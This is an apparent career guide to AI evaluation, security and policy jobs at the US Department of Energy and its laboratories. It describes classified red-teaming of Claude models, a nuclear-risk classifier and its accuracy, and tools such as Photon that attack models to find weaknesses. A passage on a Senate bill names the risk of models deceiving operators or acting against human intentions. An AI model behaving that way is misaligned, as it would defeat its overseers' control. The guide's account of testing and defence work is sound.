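# Careers in AI evaluation and policy at the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories

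## The department, its laboratories and the jobs they offer

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for energy policy, much of the country's research in the physical sciences and its nuclear weapons. It funds 17 national laboratories. Several date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and a few house some of the world's largest supercomputers. Most of DOE's work on artificial intelligence uses AI as a tool, for instance to speed up simulations of ageing warheads. A smaller group of staff study the dangers of AI itself. They test whether frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could help someone build a weapon, attack AI systems to learn how those systems fail, and advise officials on how to respond.

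DOE does this work largely because of what its staff know. Someone who tests whether a model reveals nuclear weapons knowledge has to recognise a correct answer, and many correct answers are classified.

### Headquarters, NNSA and the Office of Science

The staff at DOE's headquarters in Washington are mostly federal civil servants who set budgets, write strategy, hand out research money and oversee the laboratories. They also carry out White House directives on AI and represent DOE in talks between agencies, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) web page. They do little of the research themselves. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists 19 offices that work with AI in some way, most of them as users. One exception is the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response, which leads an "AI Assurance Testbed"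 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where staff probe models for weaknesses and judge whether they are fit for use in the electricity grid. DOE has reorganised some offices since the strategy came out in October 2025, so an applicant should check that an office still exists under the same name.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, with its own administrator. It keeps the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable and works against the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. It also leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page on national security, while DOE coordinates the assessment of chemical, biological and other threats across agencies. NNSA is therefore the most important part of the department for anyone who wants to evaluate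 models.

The Office of Science funds basic research and oversees ten of the 17 laboratories. Much of the work at those ten is open, and their staff publish it in the usual way.

### Working for a contractor

Most people who work on AI at DOE and its laboratories are not federal employees. Antoun (2026), in *Science and Technology on a Mission*, put the laboratories' workforce at more than 87,000 and noted that 16 of the 17 laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. DOE runs the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. At the contractor-operated laboratories, the government owns the site and equipment and pays for the work, and a company or university group runs the laboratory under contract and employs the staff. At Livermore, which has about 9,340 employees and an annual budget of about $3.7 billion, the employer is Lawrence Livermore National Security,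 a company that the University of California formed with the engineering firms Bechtel, BWXT and Amentum.

Operators earn a fee for running the laboratories. The University of California has put $19 million of its fee income into grants for AI research by its own faculty and affiliated laboratory staff, according to *UC “AI Science at Scale” Summit Showcases Landmark Innovations* (2026), from the university's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). If a new operator takes over a contract, it usually keeps most of the existing staff, so people can change employer without changing jobs.

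Each laboratory recruits through its own website and under its own rules. Applicants for federal jobs at headquarters usually apply through USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, and are subject to civil service procedures such as veterans' preference.

Pay differs too, because contractor employees are not on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. In early 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advertised for an AI Operations Lead at $227,430 to $288,396, which is above the top of that scale. This was a senior management job, so the salary doesn't indicate what a new researcher earns.

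On paper, contractor employees have less job protection than federal employees. Many federal employees who have finished their probation can appeal against dismissal to an independent body, the Merit Systems Protection Board. Contractor employees cannot do this and depend instead on the laboratory's policies, any union agreement and ordinary employment law. DOE does, however, have a procedure for contractor employees who suffer retaliation after reporting wrongdoing.

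How freely laboratory staff can speak about policy is less clear. The Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' involvement in party politics, does not cover employees of contractors. But the laboratories review what staff want to publish about their work, mainly to keep out classified and sensitive material. Even Antoun's eight slides carry a release number. The laboratories are also not allowed to use contract money to lobby Congress.

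Staff do publish opinions within those limits. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, argued in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that the current US defence programme predates capable machine intelligence and cannot preserve national security by itself. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL, CFCE and Livermore Lab Foundation release AI primer for state lawmakers* describes a milder document, an eight-page guide to AI's economic promise and to risks such as misinformation and system failures. The Los Alamos paper is fairly blunt for a weapons laboratory, but its criticism is of defence planning in general, so it is little evidence that staff could argue in public against one of DOE's own AI programmes.

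### The weapons laboratories and Oak Ridge

NNSA oversees three weapons laboratories. Livermore and Los Alamos, which is in New Mexico, design nuclear explosives. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of a weapon's other parts. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, belongs to the Office of Science, and a company named UT-Battelle manages it.

For an applicant, the laboratories differ mostly in secrecy. Many posts at the weapons laboratories require a security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. DOE has two levels, Q (the higher) and L. Nationality can also rule people out before clearance is considered. In one job notice, Los Alamos National Laboratory warned that citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia without green cards are not allowed to enter the weapons laboratories.

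**Livermore.** The main machine here is El Capitan, an exascale computer, which means it can do at least a quintillion (a billion billion) calculations a second. In the autumn of 2025 DOE had the three fastest supercomputers in the world. A Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place in June 2026, moving El Capitan to second (Associated Press, *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time*, 2026). El Capitan's main task is to simulate nuclear weapons so that the country need not test them underground. It does this for all three weapons laboratories, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*.

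Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's safety research is based in its Data Science Institute, which has a subject area named "Safe and Responsible AI" led by the staff scientist Bhavya Kailkhura. The laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery* describes work with specialists in materials, explosives and biology on methods to evaluate and stress-test models and to align them with scientific and security goals. The laboratory's computing pages also list two papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading academic venue, one on how robust models are and the other on how likely they are to be inaccurate. The laboratory has also hosted a workshop on AI safety for other DOE laboratories, universities and companies.

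Even so, Livermore is not a safety institute, and a safety researcher there would be in a minority. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's main AI page, *AI at LLNL*, features three research projects: a camera system that inspects 3D-printed parts, AI agents that manage computing jobs and an AI assistant that turns scientific data into pictures.

**Los Alamos.** The machine to know about at Los Alamos National Laboratory is Venado, which is much smaller than El Capitan. It ranked 19th in the world when the laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI to run the company's models on it for all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) records Venado's move to a classified network, so cleared staff can now use a commercial frontier model on secret material. In November 2026 Los Alamos reported that the laboratories were using the models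 more.

In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said it had set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group to study the benefits and risks of AI and to promote its secure use. Nick Generous, the scientist who spoke for that effort, had moved to the laboratory's National Security AI Office by November 2025, and a year later was about to lead a new office for biology and biotechnology. It is unclear whether the 2024 group still exists under that name. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a fact sheet from August, mentions only the National Security AI Office, which coordinates AI work across the laboratory. The sheet lists seven aims, including evaluating the "reliability, safety, and security" of AI and building frontier-class models from weapons test data.

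The evaluation work seems to have continued after the reshuffling. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) describes Los Alamos and OpenAI as still working together on the safety of models that handle images and sound as well as text. Applicants would do better to ask who runs those studies now than to look for the group by name.

**Sandia.** Staff at Sandia share two supercomputers, El Capitan and Venado, with the other two weapons laboratories. These are the classified resources most relevant to AI, but access to them doesn't mean that Sandia has a team studying AI risk. Anyone interested in working there should ask recruiters which group, if any, evaluates or attacks AI models, as teams at Livermore and Oak Ridge do.

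**Oak Ridge.** This laboratory has the most clearly defined team of the four, the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER). When the centre opened, its task was to deal with threats "already present" as governments and industries adopt AI, according to the laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*. CAISER's own site, *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, says that staff look for weaknesses in everything from hardware and training data to the people who use a system. They study attacks on models that process language, images, satellite data and biometrics. They also work on very small models that have to keep functioning on a battlefield or a drone while someone tries to disrupt them.

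CAISER runs its largest tests on Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's exascale supercomputer. CAISER's best-known recent product is Photon, a program that launches many attacks on an AI model at once to find its weak points. The laboratory introduced Photon in *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. Another product, Lantern, is an interactive set of tools for studying attacks.

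AI security in this sense only partly overlaps with AI safety. CAISER's researchers mostly study what an adversary can do to a model or extract from it. Some of their methods would be useful to people who worry that a capable model might pursue goals of its own, but much of their agenda is not relevant to that concern.

### Four kinds of job

*Evaluators* run structured tests of what a model can do, here mostly to find out whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Some of this is red-teaming, in which the tester poses as someone who wants to misuse the system. Erick LeBrun worked on the 2024 study in which Los Alamos and OpenAI set out to measure how much a model helps people with laboratory biology. LeBrun's title was "research scientist", and vacancies for this work may not have "evaluator" in the title, because a laboratory may hire a biologist, a nuclear physicist or a computer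 security specialist who then spends part of the week on evaluations.

*Researchers in AI safety or security* develop the methods and publish more. The clearest example is Kailkhura at Livermore, who earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Syracuse University, interned at the laboratory in 2015, became a postdoctoral researcher there the next year and joined the staff in 2018. The laboratories also employ engineers without that kind of research career, such as Jack Hutchins, who worked on Photon at Oak Ridge and has the title "robust AI engineer".

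*Programme managers* decide which projects get money and people, and oversee the work. Earl Lawrence, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, leads NNSA's work on models for the Genesis Mission, DOE's large programme for AI in science. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos scientists team up to advance the Lab's AI mission* (2026) describes him directing a one-day hackathon for about 30 members of a project that builds AI for the laboratory's own research. Lawrence leads part of a federal programme even though he works at a contractor-run laboratory rather than at headquarters.

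*Policy advisers and analysts* work at headquarters as civil servants, or at small policy centres inside the laboratories. Michael Albertson is deputy director of one of these, Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, according to IGCC's *2026 PPNT Program Speakers* (2026). The centre brings officials, officers and academics together to discuss strategy. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarises a two-day workshop it held for more than 50 people on what AI could do for national security, the armed forces and the civilian economy. The centre is a good setting for someone with a background in deterrence or arms control who wants to add AI to it, but a less natural one for someone mainly interested in how to regulate AI companies.

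A search for "AI" alone may miss some of these jobs, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that DOE uses both terms. Its announcement of awards for "Super Intelligence for science" listed 12 projects, half of which still had "AI" in their names. Los Alamos National Laboratory has changed the wording on its main AI page, now titled *Super Intelligence*, which ends with a link for people "looking for open SI positions".

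## Testing AI models for nuclear and other security risks

An AI company can hire chemists and biologists to judge whether its model gives dangerous answers in their fields. It can't easily do the same for nuclear weapons, because the people who know most about them hold classified knowledge. An ordinary physicist may read an answer about weapon design and miss a sentence that is both correct and classified. A weapons designer would spot it but isn't allowed to explain the problem to anyone without the right clearance. Even telling the company which of two answers was better could reveal classified information.

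US law adds to the difficulty. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person used only public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret". *AI "Born Secret"?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If a private tester got a good weapon design out of a chatbot, that result might also be classified and illegal to publish.

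### NNSA's work with Anthropic

The best-documented attempt to get round this is the work NNSA began in April 2024 with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. NNSA's experts could not share their secrets with the company, so the company had to bring the model to them. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA staff red-teamed it in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before.

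NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether either model revealed anything useful for building a weapon.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team, so the company could learn to recognize suspicious conversations without learning the secrets behind the indicators.

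Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories much as a spam filter does. Testing it raised another secrecy problem, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They decided to use synthetic data, which Anthropic generated by expanding a set of example prompts from NNSA into a larger set, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

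NNSA and the national laboratories supplied the nuclear knowledge and judged what was dangerous, while Anthropic's teams turned the indicators into software. An applicant whose main skill is building classifiers might have found more of that work at Anthropic.

### What 96% accuracy means

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier labeled the other 5.2% as benign.

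These percentages are consistent only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 80 harmless ones. Eighty is a small sample for concluding that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of the 80.

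The mix of prompts matters even more, because real users hardly ever try to build a nuclear weapon. With so few dangerous conversations, even a tiny rate of false alarms can produce more flags than there are real cases. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe Claude's traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous.

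| | Balanced test | Everyday traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Dangerous ones flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless ones flagged | 10 | 9,999 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 0.9% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Its accuracy is higher in everyday traffic because nearly all of that traffic is harmless and the classifier labels most of it correctly. But more than 99 of every 100 flags there are wrong, and a person or an automated system has to review them. Judging how useful such a tool is therefore requires knowing its false alarm rate on real conversations and roughly how rare dangerous ones are.

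Anthropic has published neither figure. By August 2025 it was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic and reported that it "performed well", but when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to identify them as harmless. In the table's example, a second stage that cleared 99% of the false flags and kept all the real ones would leave about 100 false flags and 95 real ones.

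The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a fair test of whether it works outside the synthetic set, but Anthropic did not describe a case in which it caught someone actually trying to build a bomb.

### How much a chatbot adds

Some nuclear experts doubt that a lack of knowledge is what stops people from building a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Its summary, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), describes access to high-quality nuclear material as the main obstacle for a malicious actor, ahead of hazardous knowledge. A chatbot can't supply that material, and the Phillips case suggests that the knowledge it supplies may matter little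 too. If a student could produce a design from library sources in 1976, a model that does the same fifty years later may not add much.

In 2024, Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios there was a "national security imperative" to find out whether models can produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. That reason for testing holds even if the tests find little.

The doubt is strongest for a terrorist group with no nuclear material. A government that runs reactors or enrichment plants already has a way to get material, so help with design could matter more to it. Radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, need no weapons-grade material. The experts' point is therefore a good reason to expect modest results from nuclear testing, but not a good reason to stop it. Only people with access to the results know how modest they have been,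 and applicants have to choose the work without seeing them.

The Frontier Model Forum prefers to start elsewhere. Its experts wanted to look at the physical and computer security of civilian nuclear sites and materials, which comes before weapon design and so, on their account, avoids the need for classified weapons knowledge. The two outcomes they feared most were the theft of material that someone could use in a bomb and sabotage that released radiation. They named three ways in which a model might help:

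- piecing together scattered public information to find a site's weak points
- planning an attack and simulating different versions of it
- writing convincing false messages to deceive staff or to find an insider willing to help

An evaluator could test some of this without handling weapon designs, and the work would suit someone with experience in computer security or in protecting power plants.

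The Forum may be too optimistic about secrecy, though. It concedes in the same document that much of the important information about security procedures, weak points and likely threats at nuclear sites is itself sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for companies to design good tests. Focusing on sites instead of weapons therefore reduces the problem of secrecy, probably, but doesn't remove it. The Forum also suggests that it may be better to stress-test the sites than the models. This may well be right, but the Forum's members make the models and so have an interest in that conclusion.

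### Who tests what in late 2026

The Department of Energy describes NNSA as the lead on nuclear and radiological risk. The laboratories' own teams study other kinds of danger. Two more agencies matter to anyone planning a career in this field: the National Security Agency (NSA), a spy agency within the Defense Department that is unrelated to NNSA, and a small testing centre at the Commerce Department.

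On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these arrangements to create a licensing system.

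DOE has no named role in this process, though the agencies in charge may coordinate with others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

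The public knows little about how the tests work. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

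Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since a published hacking test would help both hackers and developers who want a good score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in independent assessors from federally funded research centres. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, but none of DOE's laboratories, so even this reform might not bring much of the cyber work to DOE.

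The Commerce Department's AI centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the AI industry's main point of contact for government testing. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The part of CAISI most useful to DOE staff is its taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists DOE and ten of its national laboratories among the first members when the taskforce started in November 2024. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They work on joint tests in areas that include nuclear, chemical and biological security. The taskforce is one way for a laboratory scientist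 to work on a commercial model before its release.

In May 2026 the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations to that point, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and participation by evaluators from other agencies.

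Companies can contribute to testing in fields where secrecy is less of an obstacle. Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale's researchers tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Experts outside government wrote and checked the questions, which would be very hard to arrange for nuclear weapon design.

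CAISI's position has nonetheless become less secure. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that report. In response, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish again, in a letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released on 30 June.

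The halt may not have been total. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s story. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, still reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has no permanent director, and two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. One director lasted only days in April. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* names him as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A national laboratory would probably be a more stable place to work, but staff at CAISI see more companies' models.

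Older career guides may mention NSM-25, an October 2024 national security memorandum in which President Biden called on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes NSM-25 as outdated and a burden on AI adoption.

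The new memorandum gives DOE some work with AI companies, including possible joint red-team exercises. These are part of an effort to protect the companies' technology from theft and attack, not to find out whether a model could help a user build a weapon. The public text does not mention testing AI models for nuclear risks, although Trump also ordered a classified annex that may.

NNSA's lead role in testing AI models for nuclear risks therefore has less public backing than it had in 2024. DOE still claims the role on a web page without a clear date, and one bill in Congress would make testing at DOE compulsory. In August 2025, Anthropic described its evaluations with NNSA as ongoing, but it is unclear whether they still are. An applicant should ask NNSA which companies' models it now tests and how many people do the testing.

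### Using a model in weapons research

Some DOE jobs that involve frontier models on classified computers have little to do with testing the models for danger. For example, the planned uses of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, included studying how plutonium ages, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). NNSA also described using AI more generally to analyse diagnostic data and design better experiments.

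A scientist who uses a model this way wants the best possible answer about nuclear physics, to advance the weapons programme. An evaluator may ask nearly the same question to find out how much the model would help an enemy, and to try to limit that help. Someone who joins DOE out of concern about AI could have strong feelings about which job they end up doing, and job titles won't always make clear which it is. The two jobs also overlap somewhat. NNSA's list of uses for Venado includes work on guardrails against biological threats, and Los Alamos had earlier worked with OpenAI on safety.

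Partnerships like this one carry security risks of their own. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes several. Classified weapons systems run on networks with no internet connection, but much of the computing around them is more open, and AI projects often run there. Each new company or cloud service gives attackers another way in. They may not need to break into a weapons laboratory if a partner with weaker security holds the same data.

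The analysis also says that if foreign hackers broke into a laboratory's network to steal a company's unreleased model, US officials might mistake this for spying on nuclear systems. They might then respond much more forcefully than they would to ordinary commercial theft. CSIS thinks that the fear of such a response could deter some attackers, but that it also makes escalation more likely if an attack happens anyway. CSIS doesn't cite a case in which such a misunderstanding has occurred. The concern about weaker partners is better supported, since the Chinese-linked group Silk Typhoon has already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

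CSIS recommends strict identity checks for anyone who uses shared laboratory data and says the most sensitive data should stay inside the laboratories. It also wants Congress to renew the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure.

Testing programmes need similar care. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target, and a model whose developer has removed its safeguards for testing would be especially attractive to thieves.

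## FASST, the Genesis Mission and policy work at headquarters

DOE spends most of its AI money on tools for scientists, so the prospects for safety work there depend partly on how much of that work the big science programmes allow. DOE proposed one of these programmes, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in 2024, and the Genesis Mission replaced it in November 2025.

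### What FASST promised

David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, announced FASST in May 2024 and asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". The case for FASST was that companies would not build such models themselves. Helena Fu, DOE's chief AI officer at the time, said in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* that the programme would take on problems the private sector wouldn't or couldn't invest in, including DOE's national security work. DOE already had the supercomputers, the experimental data and, by its own count, 40,000 scientists at its laboratories.

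The plan had four parts:

- data: preparing DOE's scientific data, both classified and unclassified, for training AI
- computing: building the next generation of supercomputers, which would use less energy
- models: developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI models for science
- applications: using those models in science, energy and national security

Despite its name, the third part was mainly a plan to build models. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (July 2024) mentions safety near the end, as something the new data, computers and models would also help with. DOE expected its scientists to learn how large models behave by building them. NNSA's red-teaming came under the same heading, so an evaluator would have had a place in FASST, though not a central one.

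President Biden asked Congress for $455 million for FASST. Divyansh Kaushik, of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that the programme would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

The Department of Energy AI Act, a Senate bill of July 2024, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, more than five times Biden's request. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in separate bills.

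The bill was also much more specific about safety than DOE had been. It called for research on alignment, which it defined as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions", and for a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI. The programme had to cover the risks that a model could help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or with malware, deceive its operator, or act on its own against people's intentions. DOE's publicly known tests have barely covered the last two.

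The bill required DOE to hire and train at least 500 new researchers and to spend at least 10% of the money on education and training. It also required at least eight AI research centres at the laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year. It set no minimum for the risk programme, so a later energy secretary could have kept it very small.

Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct (*Department of Energy AI Act*, 2024). FASST itself was still unfunded in November 2024, according to Lockwood, who keeps online notes on supercomputing, and it did not continue after the change of administration.

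### What biosecurity researchers asked for

DOE invited comments on FASST in September 2024. One reply came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works to prevent pandemics and biological attacks. In *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*, Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) worried more about what DOE itself might build than about chatbots. A model trained on certain biological data could help someone create a pathogen able to start a pandemic, and FASST was going to prepare a lot of biological data for training.

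They wanted most of that data to stay open. For a narrow set, such as data on what makes dangerous pathogens spread or evade immunity, they wanted researchers to apply for access and show a legitimate need. They also asked DOE not to let anyone use its resources to develop a model likely to create pandemic-level risks, unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the risks. Even then, they wanted DOE not to publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

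They proposed four steps for testing. DOE would first decide which abilities could contribute to a pandemic, then set measurable limits for them, test each model before release, and respond according to how far the model exceeded a limit. The possible responses ranged from restricting who could use the model to stopping its development. Setting the limits before the tests makes it harder for people who want to release a model to explain away a bad result.

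They advised testers not to make dangerous organisms to check whether a model's designs work, to use harmless stand-ins where they need a laboratory test, and to keep detailed results secret. The response notes that biology, like nuclear weapons, has few experts who can tell whether an answer is correct, which is encouraging for applicants with that background.

Hanke and colleagues wrote about biology but said their four steps would also work for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. FASST ended too soon for DOE to make much use of the advice.

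### What the Genesis Mission pays for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. It has much the same components as FASST, including a platform that links supercomputers, datasets, AI models and laboratory equipment. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Its director is Darío Gil, a former IBM executive who is now DOE's under secretary for science. Gil has promised a trained workforce of 100,000 scientists and engineers within ten years, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

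In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments across more than 15 agencies. That month DOE chose its first 278 projects from over 5,000 proposals. According to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of them, the national laboratories lead 87, and companies and nonprofits lead the rest. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear power plants faster and more cheaply. By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects, including 12 larger awards totaling $159 million.

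Very little of this seems to concern AI safety. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 national challenges, from childhood cancer to microchips, and none is about testing AI models for danger. Three are listed under protecting the nation from emerging threats, but in those scientists would use AI as a tool to detect biological attacks, qualify new materials for nuclear weapons and trace nuclear material to its source.

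DOE's own awards follow the same pattern. The October winners listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulated fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a system that lets AI run particle accelerators. Someone will presumably have to make sure that the accelerator system doesn't cause damage, which is useful reliability work but very different from finding out whether a model would help a terrorist.

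The Johns Hopkins group's questions still apply, though, to one of the 18 challenges, which would combine large biological datasets with AI models and autonomous laboratories, where robots carry out the experiments. Hanke and colleagues had asked DOE to test how models interact with these laboratories, but the White House's description of the challenge doesn't mention any such tests. An applicant with a background in biosecurity could reasonably ask who, if anyone, is doing them.

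### Where the money comes from

Much of the Genesis money is not new. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), examined two rounds of DOE funding worth about $614 million in total. Most of it came from DOE's regular annual budget, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, or from the laboratories' own research funds.

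Some physicists believe that cuts to their programmes are funding the Genesis Mission. Almeida (2026), on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, reported that nuclear physicists at the laboratories learned in March 2026 that their programme budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding roughly level, and Almeida attributes the cut to DOE moving the money to Genesis. In November 2026, Gil "pushed back on reports" that his office was diverting research funds, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

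The lack of new money makes Almeida's account plausible but doesn't prove it. DOE could have put the Genesis name on AI projects it was going to fund anyway, without taking grants from anyone in nuclear physics. A blog that sells grant-writing tools is also weak evidence for a cut of that size. Still, a scientist considering a laboratory job outside AI should ask what has happened to the hiring group's budget since March.

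For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut the Office of Science's budget by 13%, to $7.14 billion, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). But the administration also wanted $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, mostly to support three supercomputers, and planned to take that from money Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects.

Like FASST, Genesis is vulnerable, because it rests on an executive order that the next president can revoke. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that for the work to last, Congress would have to spend more on research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission.

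### Two years inside DOE

Policy staff at headquarters work on programmes like these both before and after they are announced. From December 2023, many of those who dealt with AI worked in the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which DOE opened because Biden's executive order on AI required it. Fu ran the office. According to Taylor's *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (2023), the office's job was to coordinate research on AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors across the laboratories, find partners in universities and industry, and inform policy.

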